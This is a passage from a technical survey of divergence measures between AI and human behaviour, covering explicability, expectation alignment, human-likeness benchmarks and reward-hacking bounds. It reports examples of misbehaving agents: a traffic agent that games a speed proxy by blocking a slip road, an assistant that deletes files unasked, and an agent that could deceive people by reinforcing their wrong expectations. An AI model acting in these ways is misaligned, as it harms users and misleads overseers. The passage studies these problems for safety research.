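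Suppose the drone picks exactly the action the woman on the ground expects. In this invented example, she gives it a 90% chance of staying on its line and a 10% chance of being blown aside, but the wind makes the true chances 30% and 70%. Although the divergence in actions is zero, the difference between the expected and true outcome probabilities still adds 1.03 nats for that step. An agent trained this way therefore has a reason to avoid places where the observer misunderstands the dynamics, even if its actions there would match her expectations.

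Gong and Zhang first considered a simpler score, the average probability that the observer gives to the agent's trajectories. They rejected it because a trajectory should occur about as often as the observer expects, not more often. The simpler score would favour an agent that always repeats the most likely trajectory, like the assistant that always asks.

Calculating the divergence requires the observer's expected policy and her beliefs about the dynamics, and asking her for either is impractical. Gong and Zhang's solution is to learn only the combination that matters:

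u(step) = ln(her probability for the next state) + ln(her probability for the action)

They call this the *surrogate reward*. It is minus the surprisal of one step. By the identity at the start of this section, a KL divergence is average surprisal minus entropy, so the agent can maximise, step by step,

reward + λ × (u + entropy of the real dynamics + entropy of the agent's policy)

with later steps discounted. (Discounting the terms after λ makes this an approximation of the original objective.) The policy entropy rewards variety in the agent's actions, which keeps it from settling on the most expected one. The entropy of the dynamics favours places where outcomes are random. Gong and Zhang explain that the agent's choices matter less there, so its trajectory is more likely to match what she expects even if the policies differ. However, randomness helps only where she expects it too. Where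 she doesn't, an accurate surrogate reward is low enough to cancel the gain.

To learn the surrogate reward, the agent shows the observer pairs of short trajectory segments and asks which she finds more expected. The learning method assumes that she picks each segment with probability proportional to the exponential of its total surrogate reward. For single actions on the full disk, she would then call asking more expected than archiving 0.70/(0.70 + 0.29) = 71% of the time, and archiving more expected than deleting 97% of the time. Training adjusts a neural network's estimate of u until it predicts her answers well.

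Gong and Zhang prove that only one surrogate reward exactly reproduces the trajectories the observer expects, but finding it would require comparing every pair of trajectories. In practice, they rescale whatever the network learns. The rescaled values are no longer in nats, so the meaning of λ changes from task to task, and they set it by hand each time.

They also assume that the observer expects noisily rational behavior, which means she assigns higher probabilities to actions that are better under her own model of the task, but is never certain of any action. The noise also keeps the divergence finite. If she expected only the best action, she would assign every other action a probability of zero, and any departure from the best action would make the divergence infinite.

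### Ice, sand and a pit

The first experiments used simulated observers on four small courses, each a seven-by-seven area that an agent had to cross. The agent earned 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 100 for falling into a pit. On two courses, the observer wrongly believed that the agent was more likely to fall into the pit when close to it. On the other two, she thought it would slip on an icy road and do well on a sandy one. In reality, the agent did well on ice, but on one of these courses it easily got stuck in sand, and on the other sand only slowed it.

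Gong and Zhang compared their method with an agent that used only the engineers' reward, one that used only the observer's judgements, and one that learned a policy from each and multiplied the two policies' probabilities. The table gives the average return over 100 runs.

| Course | Explicable Policy Search | Engineers' reward only | Observer's judgements only | Policies multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
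| Pit, first position | 95.5 | 97.5 | 74.5 | 93.9 |
| Pit, second position | 94.1 | 95.7 | 23.3 | 95.6 |
| Sand that traps the agent | 96.8 | 94.5 | −50.8 | −178.8 |
| Sand that slows the agent | 92.4 | 93.3 | 26.5 | 90.1 |

On the pit courses, the explicable agent took a detour that the reward-only agent did not. It crossed the ice, against the observer's expectation, where sand would trap it, but took the sandy road where sand would only slow it down, losing about one point. Multiplying policies failed badly on the third course. If one policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the product weights both actions equally and gives no guidance on which to choose.

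Gong and Zhang also report that their explicable agent had the highest explicability score on all four courses, but this is harder to accept. They define the score as minus a KL divergence, so it can't be above zero, yet most of the reported scores are near 90 and closely follow the returns. The scores look like the return minus a penalty. If so, subtracting them from the returns gives the penalty, and the ranking changes. On the first course, the explicable agent's penalty is 0.66, the lowest of the four, and the reward-only agent's is 4.89. But on the course where sand traps the agent, the explicable agent's penalty is 2.08, against 0.03 for the agent that learned only from the observer's judgements. This is expected, because the explicable agent rightly went against the observer's expectations there.

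### A car on a sleety road

The driving study used real people. In its scenario, an automated car follows another on a motorway in sleet, and the car in front suddenly slows down. Braking works poorly on the slippery road, so the best response is to steer into the next lane.

Gong and Zhang recruited 15 people online to train the agents and excluded one who failed an attention check. They first showed the participants how the car brakes in normal conditions, then told them about the sleet and asked which of several braking results they expected. Twelve of the 14 expected the car to slow down effectively. The participants then trained the agents by comparing pairs of driving segments.

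The agent that used only the engineers' reward steered away at once. The agent that used only the participants' judgements braked, stayed in its lane and came dangerously close to the car in front. The explicable agent braked first and then changed lanes. A new group of participants, who knew about the sleet, watched all three agents and rated them from 1 to 10.

| Agent | Average rating | Standard deviation | Average return |
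|---|---|---|---|
| Explicable Policy Search | 7.6 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Participants' judgements only | 5.9 | 2.2 | 9.6 |
| Engineers' reward only | 5.0 | 2.3 | 11.9 |

Only 11 people gave valid ratings. The ratings of the three agents differed significantly in an analysis of variance (p = 0.037), but this doesn't establish that the explicable agent was rated higher than each of the others. The test treated the 33 ratings as independent, although each person had rated all three agents. The participants rated how good the driving was, which isn't quite the same as how expected it was.

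On average, the raters gave the car that nearly hit another a better rating than the car that avoided it most efficiently. With so few raters, the gap of 0.9 may be chance, but it fits what the first group believed about brakes. An agent trained only to match those expectations would have learned to drive dangerously.

### When the expectation is dangerous

The weight λ is meant to prevent this, but it only sets the trade-off between reward and divergence. Suppose the user's previous assistant always cleared her disk by deleting old files, so she expects the next one to ask with probability 0.05, archive with probability 0.05 and delete with probability 0.90. An assistant that always deletes has a divergence of 0.105 nats from her expected policy. One that follows the human column, and almost never deletes unasked, has a divergence of 2.31 nats. If λ is 1 and the reward deducts one point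 for each unasked deletion, the deleting assistant scores higher, at −1.1 compared with −2.3 for the careful one.

Deducting three points would reverse the order. But the engineer would have to know in advance how the value of a lost file compares with the user's expectations, which are measured in nats on a learned scale that has been rescaled.

*Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) replaces the trade-off weight with limits. The agent matches the observer's expectations as closely as it can while keeping its average return above one threshold and its average safety penalty below another. In the disk example, a limit of one unrequested deletion per hundred requests rules out the deleting assistant, however strongly the user expects it to delete files. The engineer still has to choose the limits, but their meaning is clear. The training method also tries to keep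 the agent within them while it learns.

In one simulation, the observer didn't know that some areas were hazardous and wrongly thought that some boxes were fragile. An agent that followed only its own task reward pushed a box aside, and agents that took her expectations into account without a safety limit drove through the hazards. The safe agent, which took her expectations into account within a safety limit, avoided both the boxes and the hazards. Since none of the other agents had a safety limit, this mainly shows that such a limit is needed. In a test with a physical robot arm, the user expected a cup to appear near him, but a glass (represented by a plastic bottle) stood in the way. An agent that directly followed his expectation tipped the glass over, while the safe agent gently pushed it aside and then put down the cup.

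Hanni and colleagues simplify the method by dropping both entropy terms, because they are hard to scale against the surrogate reward. They acknowledge that the agent then seeks the most expected trajectory it can produce, whereas the original method matched a whole distribution. This objective leads to an assistant that always asks. The safety limits don't restore the lost variety, and because they apply to averages, a single run can still violate them. If the limits on return and safety conflict, there may be no solution. In all their tests, Hanni and colleagues assumed that the agent already had an accurate surrogate reward, so they didn't test whether it could learn one from people.

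A safety limit protects the observer only from dangers the engineer has foreseen, and it doesn't correct her mistaken belief. A drone that flies nearly straight to please her gives her less reason to suspect the wind. Gong and Zhang assume that her beliefs change little as she watches. They consider this reasonable for stubborn biases but not when she merely lacks information, as she does in the drone example. In the extreme case, which Kulkarni and colleagues raise as a topic for future work, an agent could deceive people by conforming to their wrong expectations or reinforcing them.

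### Expectations as evidence about a reward

All these methods treat the engineers' reward as correct and weigh the observer's expectations against it. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, consider a person who writes the reward herself, choosing one that she believes will produce the outcomes she wants. If she is wrong about the agent or its environment, the reward can fail even though it was a sound choice given her beliefs. Her expectations then become evidence of what she meant.

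Mechergui and Sreedharan use "expectation" to mean a requirement about states of the world, such as never entering one state or reaching another at least some of the time, whereas in work on explicability it means a prediction of what the agent will do. They call a reward *misspecified* if the requirements hold in the person's own model of the task but some policy that is optimal for that reward in the real task violates them.

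Mechergui and Sreedharan's basic example has two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor has mixed them up, so any reward she would accept makes it optimal to press the unsafe switch. They conclude that there may be no single "true" reward that works in both her model and the real world, in which case any method that tries to recover one would fail.

The conclusion depends on how the paper defines rewards. Each reward attaches to an action in a state, so here the supervisor can only reward pressing a switch. If the supervisor could reward arriving in the safe state, the same reward would be correct in both models. The example is still a fair warning, because people often reward the steps they think will lead to a goal as well as the goal itself.

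Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm works backwards from the reward a person has stated. It first finds the policies that would be optimal if her model of the task were true. None of these policies can visit a state she forbids, since she would then have rejected the reward, and all of them must visit any state she wants the agent to reach. So the states that none of them visit might be forbidden, and the states that all of them visit might be goals. The agent then looks for a policy that, in the real world, avoids every state that might be forbidden and reaches every state that might be a goal. If there is none, it asks her about the states that cause the conflict and tries again.

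They tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world with up to 144 cells. It asked an average of 1.4 to 14 questions, depending on the task, and took an average of less than four minutes on the slowest task. A simplified version of inverse reward design, an earlier method that treats the stated reward as a clue to the true one, asked no questions and violated an average of 0.9 to 6 expectations. The algorithm is guaranteed never to return a policy that violates an expectation, but only if the agent has an exact copy of the person's model and she answers every question correctly. In the tests, the program looked up the answers rather than asking a person.

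The two approaches can lead to opposite actions. In the switch example, an agent that minimised surprise would press the switch the supervisor expects and end up in the unsafe state. An expectation-aligned agent would surprise her by pressing the other switch, but it would reach the state she wants.

In the full-disk example, a user might believe that the assistant can reach only her downloads folder, so she rewards it for every gigabyte it frees and includes no penalty for deleting her photographs. But the assistant can reach the photographs too. If it only maximised her reward, it would delete them. Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm would list the loss of the photographs as a state that might be forbidden, so the assistant would have to free the space some other way or ask her first.

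## Estimating the divergence from data

The disk-space example takes the human probabilities as given, but in practice they are unknown. A person can't say whether she would archive a colleague's files 29% or 35% of the time, and an observer sees only what she did on one occasion. Researchers therefore estimate the probabilities from recorded choices, either by counting how often people chose each action or by training a model to predict their choices.

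### Counting actions

Counting past choices works when the same situation recurs often. In their scheme for deciding whether a human or an AI should act, Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó use an action's share of past choices in a state as its probability.

Rare actions make KL divergence hard to estimate. If people delete unasked once in a hundred requests, about 37% of records with a hundred human decisions contain no deletion, and the estimate of KL(AI || human) is infinite. A common remedy is to add one to every count, but the estimate then depends on the length of the record. Suppose the record of the careful administrator, who never deletes unasked, shows 70% questions and 30% archives. The true KL(AI || administrator) is infinite, but after adding one to each count, the estimate is 0.027 nats for a record of ten requests, 0.186 for a hundred and 0.638 for ten thousand. Someone with only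 ten requests would wrongly conclude that the AI behaves much as the administrator does.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite. In the version of the scheme that Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó simulate, the AI acts when the divergence is below the lower of two thresholds, and the human acts when it is above the upper one. In between, the human acts with a probability equal to the divergence in bits, so at 0.4 bits the human takes over in 40% of cases. They use the divergence as a stand-in for the human's decision because nobody knows in advance when a real person would step in, and it can serve as a probability because it lies between 0 and 1. They offer no evidence that people intervene at this rate. The smallest lower threshold they tried was 0.20, so our assistant, at 0.049 bits, would act alone at every setting, even when deleting.

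The simulations have two states, two actions and no human participants. After 200 steps the two policies usually still differ, and by 15,000 steps they coincide in most configurations. The AI's policy always moves towards the action that the human or the AI took. The simulated human's policy moves only when the two policies already agree, which is also when the AI is acting, so the human learns from the AI too. We therefore can't tell from a divergence of zero which of them changed. Real logs have a similar problem once an assistant handles most requests, because they contain few new human choices to count.

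### What demonstrations can measure

Many situations never repeat exactly, which leaves a single human choice for each. That is still enough to estimate one direction of KL, provided the AI's probabilities are available. Swapping the roles in the surprisal identity gives

KL(human || AI) = average surprisal of the human's actions under the AI's policy − entropy of the human policy

Recorded choices give an estimate of the first term, the average surprisal of human choices under the AI's policy. If seventy of a hundred people ask a question, twenty-nine archive and one deletes, this average is 0.774 nats. The human entropy is 0.655 nats, so the divergence is 0.119 nats, as before. If each situation has only one recorded choice, the human entropy is unknown. But it doesn't depend on the AI, so leaving it out doesn't change the ranking of AIs scored on the same records.

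Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, rely on this when they train agents to respect constraints that an expert obeys but never states. They point out that demonstrations let them calculate KL(expert || agent) but not KL(agent || expert), since the agent has no access to the expert's policy. They also drop the expert's entropy, assuming that the expert always takes the same action in a given state. This doesn't affect which policy is best in training, because the entropy is a constant, but it would change the measured divergence in our example from 0.119 to 0.774.

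Behavioural cloning minimises the same quantity. *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters* (2020) notes that cloning needs no interaction with the environment but suffers from *covariate shift*, in which the learner's own actions take it to different states from the expert's. The demonstrations contain little information about how to act in those states.

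Estimating KL(AI || human) requires the human's probability for everything the AI does, including actions no human in the data took. This direction is still useful for safety because minimising it discourages actions a human would be unlikely to take. Suppose an expert sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, and the learner can only represent steering as a bell curve around one angle. If the learner must cover all the demonstrations, it will centre the curve on the obstacle. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) prefers KL(agent || expert) for this reason, accepting less variety in return for fewer actions unlike any the expert demonstrated.

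*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) gives one way to estimate this direction. The learner acts, and the expert then says what she would have done in each state it reached. This produces two sets of actions for the same states. A *density-ratio estimator*, a model trained on both sets, learns how much more probable each action is under one policy than under the other. This ratio is the multiplier our supervisor used when reading the log, but the estimator learns it without using either column of probabilities.

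A person supplies much less information than a model would, because we see only the person's actions and not the probability of each possible action. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) compares learners that see a teacher's full probabilities in each state with learners that see only the teacher's actions. Its analysis of the second group needs a stronger assumption, that the likelihood ratio of whole trajectories under the learner's and teacher's policies is bounded. This assumption fails when an assistant sometimes deletes files and the person it is compared with never would.

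Without an expert on call, researchers have to train a model of human choices and use its probabilities in place of hers.

### Language models as predictors of people

The largest study of this kind, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), works in the direction that demonstrations allow, scoring human answers by their probability under a model. It collected Psych-201, a set of transcripts from hundreds of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. Each transcript contains a participant's whole session, with the instructions, what she saw and what she answered. A language model reads it and, at each response, assigns a probability to the answer she gave. The score is the average surprisal of those answers, so lower is better.

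The score measures how closely a model's predictions match human responses, whether or not those responses are correct. In one transcript, a participant has to press one key for English words and another for non-words, and she presses the non-word key for "seaplane". A model that assigns nearly all its probability to the correct key scores badly on that response.

Binz and colleagues compared *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions, reason step by step or process images. They scored three families of open models (Qwen, Llama and Olmo) on how well they predicted the choices of participants set aside for testing. The further training, or *post-training*, made these predictions worse in almost every comparison. The effect, measured as Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the spread of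 the individual values), was 0.11 for instruction training, 0.14 for reasoning and 0.07 for vision. By the usual convention even 0.2 is small, so the effect is notable mainly for its consistency. For Qwen models trained to follow instructions, however, it grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.04, 0.13 and then 0.16 in version 3.5, even as the base models became better at predicting people.

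A base model and its post-trained version are scored on the same human answers, so the unknown entropy of those answers cancels when we subtract one average surprisal from the other. Each model's own score still includes that entropy. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, had an average surprisal of 1.557, and nobody knows how much of that is due to the model's shortcomings rather than the unpredictability of people.

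In the experiments with a fixed set of options, Binz and colleagues found that post-training also lowered the share of human choices that matched the model's most likely answer. More confident predictions alone can't explain this drop, because they would leave the most likely answer unchanged. They could only worsen the model's score, since a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer scores very badly whenever a person gives another. Post-training must therefore also have changed which answers were most likely. The gap was largest in tasks about language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct reasoning overwrites human biases that the base models had picked up.

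Further training doesn't always have this effect. Centaur, a model trained on human choices from an earlier, smaller collection, predicted people better than its base model did on tasks outside its training set (d = 0.28).

### A network in place of the human

All these tests measure what a model would do after a history that some person produced. An agent acting on its own produces its own history, which may not match any person's. To measure human-likeness under those conditions, Cao and colleagues built MindGym, which turns their 25 psychological tasks into interactive text environments where an agent's choices can affect what it encounters next.

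For each task, Cao and colleagues trained a small recurrent neural network to predict people's next choice from the current options and everything that had happened so far. This kind of network reads a sequence step by step and carries a summary of it forward. In the 23 tasks with a fixed set of choices, the networks' accuracy in predicting new participants' choices was on average 38 percentage points higher than random guessing. The researchers then froze the networks and used them as the human policy.

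The agent they tested, mini-psych-agent, combines a language model with a program that manages its memory. They ran it on three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash), each with five memory settings. The likelihood-based score is the average log probability the network gives to the agent's actions. *Completeness* rescales this score so that random choice scores 0 and new human participants score 1. Averaged over models and tasks, completeness rose from 0.664 without memory to 0.885 with some form of memory.

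The KL divergence from the human network changed much less, so the step towards human behaviour may be smaller than it looks. The next table gives both measures for the two models whose action probabilities were available. Completeness covers 23 tasks, and KL(agent || network), in nats per decision, covers 20.

| What the agent sees of its past | DeepSeek completeness | DeepSeek KL | Qwen completeness | Qwen KL |
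|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.623 | 0.200 | 0.536 | 0.166 |
| Its full history | 0.944 | 0.146 | 0.835 | 0.136 |
| The last six steps | 0.889 | 0.192 | 0.775 | 0.148 |
| The six steps most like the present one | 0.869 | 0.241 | 0.750 | 0.186 |
| Summaries of the past, split at surprising events | 0.926 | 0.186 | 0.806 | 0.139 |

By the surprisal identity, the expected score is minus the sum of the agent's entropy and its KL divergence from the human policy, so the score can rise without the divergence falling. Giving DeepSeek its full history raised its score by 0.228 nats, of which 0.174 came from lower entropy and 0.054 from lower divergence. Across the two models, lower entropy accounted for 76 to 95% of the gain when the agents were given full history, the last six steps or summaries. Retrieving similar steps raised the agents' scores even though it increased their divergence from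 the human policy.

Even the modest drop in KL is uncertain. None of the changes from the setting without memory remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A second estimate of KL, based on the probabilities of the actions the agent took, puts DeepSeek's improvement with full history at 0.024 nats instead of 0.054, with an interval that includes zero. The differences between kinds of memory are better established. For both models, the agent was further from the human policy when given retrieved similar steps than when given the full history.

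The likelihood-based score can be misleading, as results from the N-back task show. Participants see letters one at a time and say whether each matches the letter N places earlier. An agent can always answer "non-match" without learning or remembering anything, and its balanced accuracy, which gives matches and non-matches equal weight, is no better than chance. Yet its average log probability is −0.249, higher than the −0.458 of real participants. Its KL divergence is 0.249, the negative of its average log probability, because an agent that never varies its answer has zero entropy. The KL divergence is about zero for participants and between 0.042 and 0.197 for the DeepSeek and Qwen agents with memory.

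GPT without memory came close to this strategy, answering "non-match" 96.3% of the time. With its full history, its balanced accuracy rose from 49.7% to 77.5%, but its completeness fell from 1.101 to 0.975. By the completeness score, GPT was therefore less human-like when it had begun to do the task than when it gave almost the same answer every time.

KL is a better measure here, but in this direction it can still give only a small penalty to an agent that leaves out most of what people do, as the assistant that always asks did. A policy that always takes the human network's most likely action has an average KL of 0.130 over the 20 tasks, slightly lower than that of any language-model agent. The direction also explains why predictability helped the agents of Cao and colleagues, whereas an overconfident model would have scored worse in the study by Binz and colleagues.

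### Replay and closed-loop testing

Psych-201 transcripts test a model by *replay*. After each response, the model continues from the participant's real history, regardless of what it would have chosen. Every model faces the same situations, so the comparison is well controlled. But replay also hides how errors build up, because the model's own choices never affect what it sees next. The transcript may present option A as the model's previous choice when the model would almost certainly have picked B.

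In *closed-loop* testing, the agent's own actions determine what happens next. Cao and colleagues compared this with replay in 160 matched pairs of runs, covering four tasks, four of the memory settings and the two models whose probabilities were available. In the replay runs, the agent proposed an action at each step, but the environment followed a fixed history. These histories were sampled from the human networks, not recorded from people.

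During replay, the agents' proposals differed from the imposed actions about half the time (between 43 and 53%, depending on the memory setting). In a task where players choose a door and then another door beyond it, the second-stage options differed between replay and closed-loop runs in two-thirds of the rounds, so the agents faced different situations. Memory raised the likelihood-based score by 0.389 nats under replay and 0.265 in the closed loop. The interval for the difference runs from −0.117 to 0.519, so four tasks are too few to say that replay exaggerates the benefit. The best memory setting differed between replay and the closed loop in four of the eight combinations of task and model, which is a problem for anyone using replay to choose a setting.

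A closed loop also allows comparison of whole runs, which revealed habits that did not show up in the step-by-step scores. In the door task, GPT with its full history reached a completeness of 1.249, well above the human level, but it went back to the same first door 95.8% of the time. The human network, playing by itself, averaged 49.5%. Once an agent has chosen a door many times, a person with that history may be quite likely to choose it again, so each repetition gets a good score even though people rarely build up such a history. In another task, players pump up a balloon for points and lose them if it bursts. People attempted about 37 pumps per balloon, while the agents' averages ranged from 1.5 to 5.3.

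### Where the estimates go wrong

A network can predict people very well and still give a poor estimate of how far an AI is from them. Suppose a model of the human column gives deletion a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.01, and makes archiving 0.01 less likely to compensate. When the model is tested on human choices, its average surprisal is only 0.003 nats above the best possible. But it gives an estimate of 0.135 for KL(AI || human), when the correct value is 0.191. The error in the estimate is 17 times the error in the test because the AI deletes much more often than people do. Agents trained against such a model can seek out its mistakes, but the estimate will be wrong even for an agent with no incentive to do so.

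The danger is greatest in states that no human in the data visited, because the network can't be tested there. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their networks extrapolate in these states, and that the direct remedy is to put people into histories the agents have created and record what the people do. This would again require an expert on call, at least for a sample of states.

Averaging over people causes a different error. Suppose half of all colleagues always ask before touching files and the other half always archive. The population asks half the time, so an assistant that tosses a coin for each request matches it perfectly on any single request. Over ten requests, though, every colleague does the same thing ten times, while the assistant does so in only one run out of 512. Conditioning on history is useful here because a network that takes earlier choices as input can detect this consistency.

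Describing the person seems to help much less. Binz and colleagues gave their models each participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results, where available. The effect on predictions of participants' answers ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 in Cohen's d. The descriptions may have added little because the transcripts already contained participants' earlier answers.

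Sometimes the AI's probabilities are unavailable. The interface to GPT-5.6 Luna returned none, so the model with the highest completeness has no KL estimate. For the other two models, Cao and colleagues resubmitted over 180,000 saved requests and recorded the probabilities of the five most likely *tokens*, the units in which a language model writes. This was practical because each action was a single number and the models answered without extended reasoning. When a model reasons first, many chains of thought can lead to the same action, and the action's true probability is a sum over all of them. Running the model many times and counting its actions would give an estimate, but this would take a lot of compute and could easily miss rare actions.

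Finally, the human and the AI may not have done the same task. In the Stroop experiment, people have to name the ink colour of a colour word, which is hard when the word "red" is printed in green. The agents instead read the word with a note of its printed colour, which removed the visual conflict that the experiment depends on. Cao and colleagues collected no human data on the text versions, so some of the measured divergence may come from the change of format. Format also affects the models, since post-trained models predicted people's answers less well when Binz and colleagues put the same transcripts in the chat layout that those models normally receive.

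## Similar actions, different outcomes

In the door task, the individual choices of language-model agents scored as human-like, but over a whole run the agents returned to the same door far more often than people do. Small differences in each state can also add up to very different outcomes, so a divergence measured state by state may give little warning of harm.

### Adding up the steps

Suppose an assistant and a human colleague each have to sort 500 folders. At every folder there is a small chance of wiping the only backup, which nobody can restore. The human makes this slip with probability 0.0001 per folder, and the AI with probability 0.01. For one folder,

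KL(AI || human) = 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.9999) = 0.036 nats

This divergence is less than a fifth of the 0.191 nats in the full-disk example. Yet across 500 folders, the human's chance of wiping the backup is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%, while the AI's is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%.

The *chain rule* gives the divergence for the whole run. If human and AI work in the same environment, its probabilities for what follows each action cancel when we divide a trajectory's probability under the AI's policy by its probability under the human's. The log of that ratio is then a sum with one term per step, and averaging it over the AI's runs gives

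KL(AI's trajectories || human's trajectories) = expected sum of KL(AI || human) over the states the AI passes through

The average divergence must use states from the AI's own runs, because a human data set would leave out states that only the AI reaches.

In the backup example, if the human and the AI behave identically once the backup is gone, later steps add nothing to the divergence. The AI sorts about 99 folders on average before the backup is gone or the task is finished, so the total is 99 × 0.036, or about 3.6 nats. Averaging over all 500 steps would give only 0.007 nats per step, because the backup is already gone for about four-fifths of the run on average.

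### Where a policy spends its time

The *occupancy measure* describes how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted:

occupancy(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t)

Here γ is the discount factor, t counts steps from zero, and the factor 1 − γ makes the values add up to 1. If a run has a probability of 1 − γ of ending after each step, the occupancy measure is the probability that its last step was action a in state s. With γ = 0.99, such a run lasts 100 steps on average.

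At that discount, 1% of the human's occupancy is in states where the backup is gone, compared with 50% of the AI's. If each step earns a reward of 1 while the backup exists and 0 afterwards, their *normalised returns* (the discounted total multiplied by 1 − γ) are 0.990 and 0.503. The normalised return is always the average reward under the occupancy measure, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return for any reward function.

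### How far the returns can differ

Let ε be the total variation between the two policies' action distributions, averaged over the states the AI visits, and let D be the total variation between their state occupancies. Each occupancy is a mixture of the starting-state distribution, with weight 1 − γ, and the distribution reached by taking one step from that occupancy, with weight γ. The starting-state distribution is the same for both policies. After one step, the difference is at most D + ε, because the shared environment can't enlarge the existing difference D and the difference in actions adds at most ε. So D ≤ γ(D + ε), which rearranges to D ≤ γε/(1 − γ).

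Counting the actions as well as the states adds at most another ε, for a total of ε/(1 − γ). When every reward lies between 0 and 1, the returns can't differ by more than the total variation between the occupancy measures, and therefore

difference in normalised return ≤ average total variation per state / (1 − γ)

*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) derives the occupancy part this way, and *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the bound on returns. *Federated Offline Policy Optimization with Dual Regularization* (2024) uses the largest total variation in any state instead of the average, which gives a safer but looser bound.

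In the backup example, the average total variation is only 0.0050. Multiplying it by the factor 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here, gives a limit of 0.497 on the difference in return. The actual difference is 0.488, so the factor is not just the result of a cautious proof.

Pinsker's inequality turns a KL divergence into such a guarantee. *Model-Augmented Actor-Critic* (2020) states that the total variation between two policies is at most √(KL/2), so an average KL of 0.02 nats per state means an average total variation of at most 0.1. Applying the inequality once to the divergence of the whole run instead gives a limit of √(KL/(2(1 − γ))), which is tighter for long runs.

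| Discount | Average length of run | Limit, Pinsker at each step | Limit, Pinsker for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 1 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 10 | 1.00 |

Normalised returns lie between 0 and 1 here, so a limit of 1 or more on the difference between the two policies' returns rules nothing out. At a discount of 0, the returns differ by at most 0.1, but at 0.99 neither calculation gives a limit below 1. In the backup example, the AI does lose about half the return at a discount of 0.99, although its average divergence is only 0.018 nats per state. Even with the tighter calculation, lowering the limit to 0.1 at that discount would require a divergence of 0.0002 nats per state.

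The inequality holds in only one direction. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference* points out that when every action in a state leads to the same next states, two policies can differ there by any amount without affecting which states follow. For example, an assistant that lists files by date where people list them by name may differ from them at every step and still leave the disk in the same condition.

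### Correlated proxies and reward hacking

These bounds on the damage hold for any reward. A designer usually knows a little more, because she has written or learned a *proxy reward* that resembles the *true reward*, meaning what she wants. *Reward hacking* is, roughly, scoring well on the proxy but badly on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues define it exactly, using a reference policy that they call the base policy.

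They first define a proxy reward by its correlation with the true reward. A proxy is *r-correlated* if this correlation is r, with r above zero, over the state-action pairs that the reference policy produces, weighted by its occupancy measure. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

The first condition excludes rewards that never tracked the goal. Maximising the negative of the true reward ends badly, but nobody would say that the agent had found a loophole. Under the second condition, a policy that beats the reference isn't hacking, even if its results are mediocre and it gets some of its score by exploiting the proxy's flaws.

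Earlier definitions were hard to apply. Under one, a proxy was unhackable only if it was a rescaled version of the true reward. Work on robust decision-making assumed that the proxy and the true reward never differ by more than a fixed amount. Laidlaw and colleagues allow any difference in situations the reference policy never reaches. They also prove that a reward learned from data can meet their definition. If its mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most a tenth of the variance of the true reward, its correlation with the true reward is at least 0.9.

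The main example is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars merge onto a motorway with human drivers. The true reward is a short average commute and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. The two are correlated when every car is driven as a human would drive it. An agent trained on speed alone parks on the slip road and blocks it. Traffic on the motorway then moves quickly, while the cars behind the agent never arrive.

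### A lower bound on the true reward

Human drivers hardly ever stop there for good, which suggests penalising an agent for reaching situations that are rare under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any policy,

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √(1 − r²) × √χ²)

Each gain is relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy's occupancy measure from the reference policy's.

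The proof splits the standardised proxy into r times the standardised true reward and a remainder. The remainder, which is the part of the proxy an agent could exploit, has a mean of zero and a variance of 1 − r² under the reference policy. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality implies that moving from one occupancy measure to another can change the mean of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The remainder can therefore contribute at most √(1 − r²) × √χ² to the proxy gain, and the rest must come from the true reward.

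Suppose r is 0.8 and a policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the same proxy gain is compatible with a loss of 0.25.

The resulting training objective is the proxy return minus a multiple of √χ². The multiple is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the proxy, so a better proxy needs a smaller penalty. The lower bound is zero for the reference policy, so a policy that maximises the bound can't do worse than the reference on the true reward.

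The bound can limit how much true reward is lost, but it doesn't ensure an improvement. A policy's proxy gain can't exceed √χ², and the bound guarantees a gain in true reward only if the proxy gain is at least 60% of that maximum when r is 0.8, or 95% when r is 0.3. For every r, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task in which some policy beats the reference on both rewards but no policy makes the bound positive. If the agent ever does something the reference policy never does, χ² is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The designer also doesn't know r, because she can't see the true reward.

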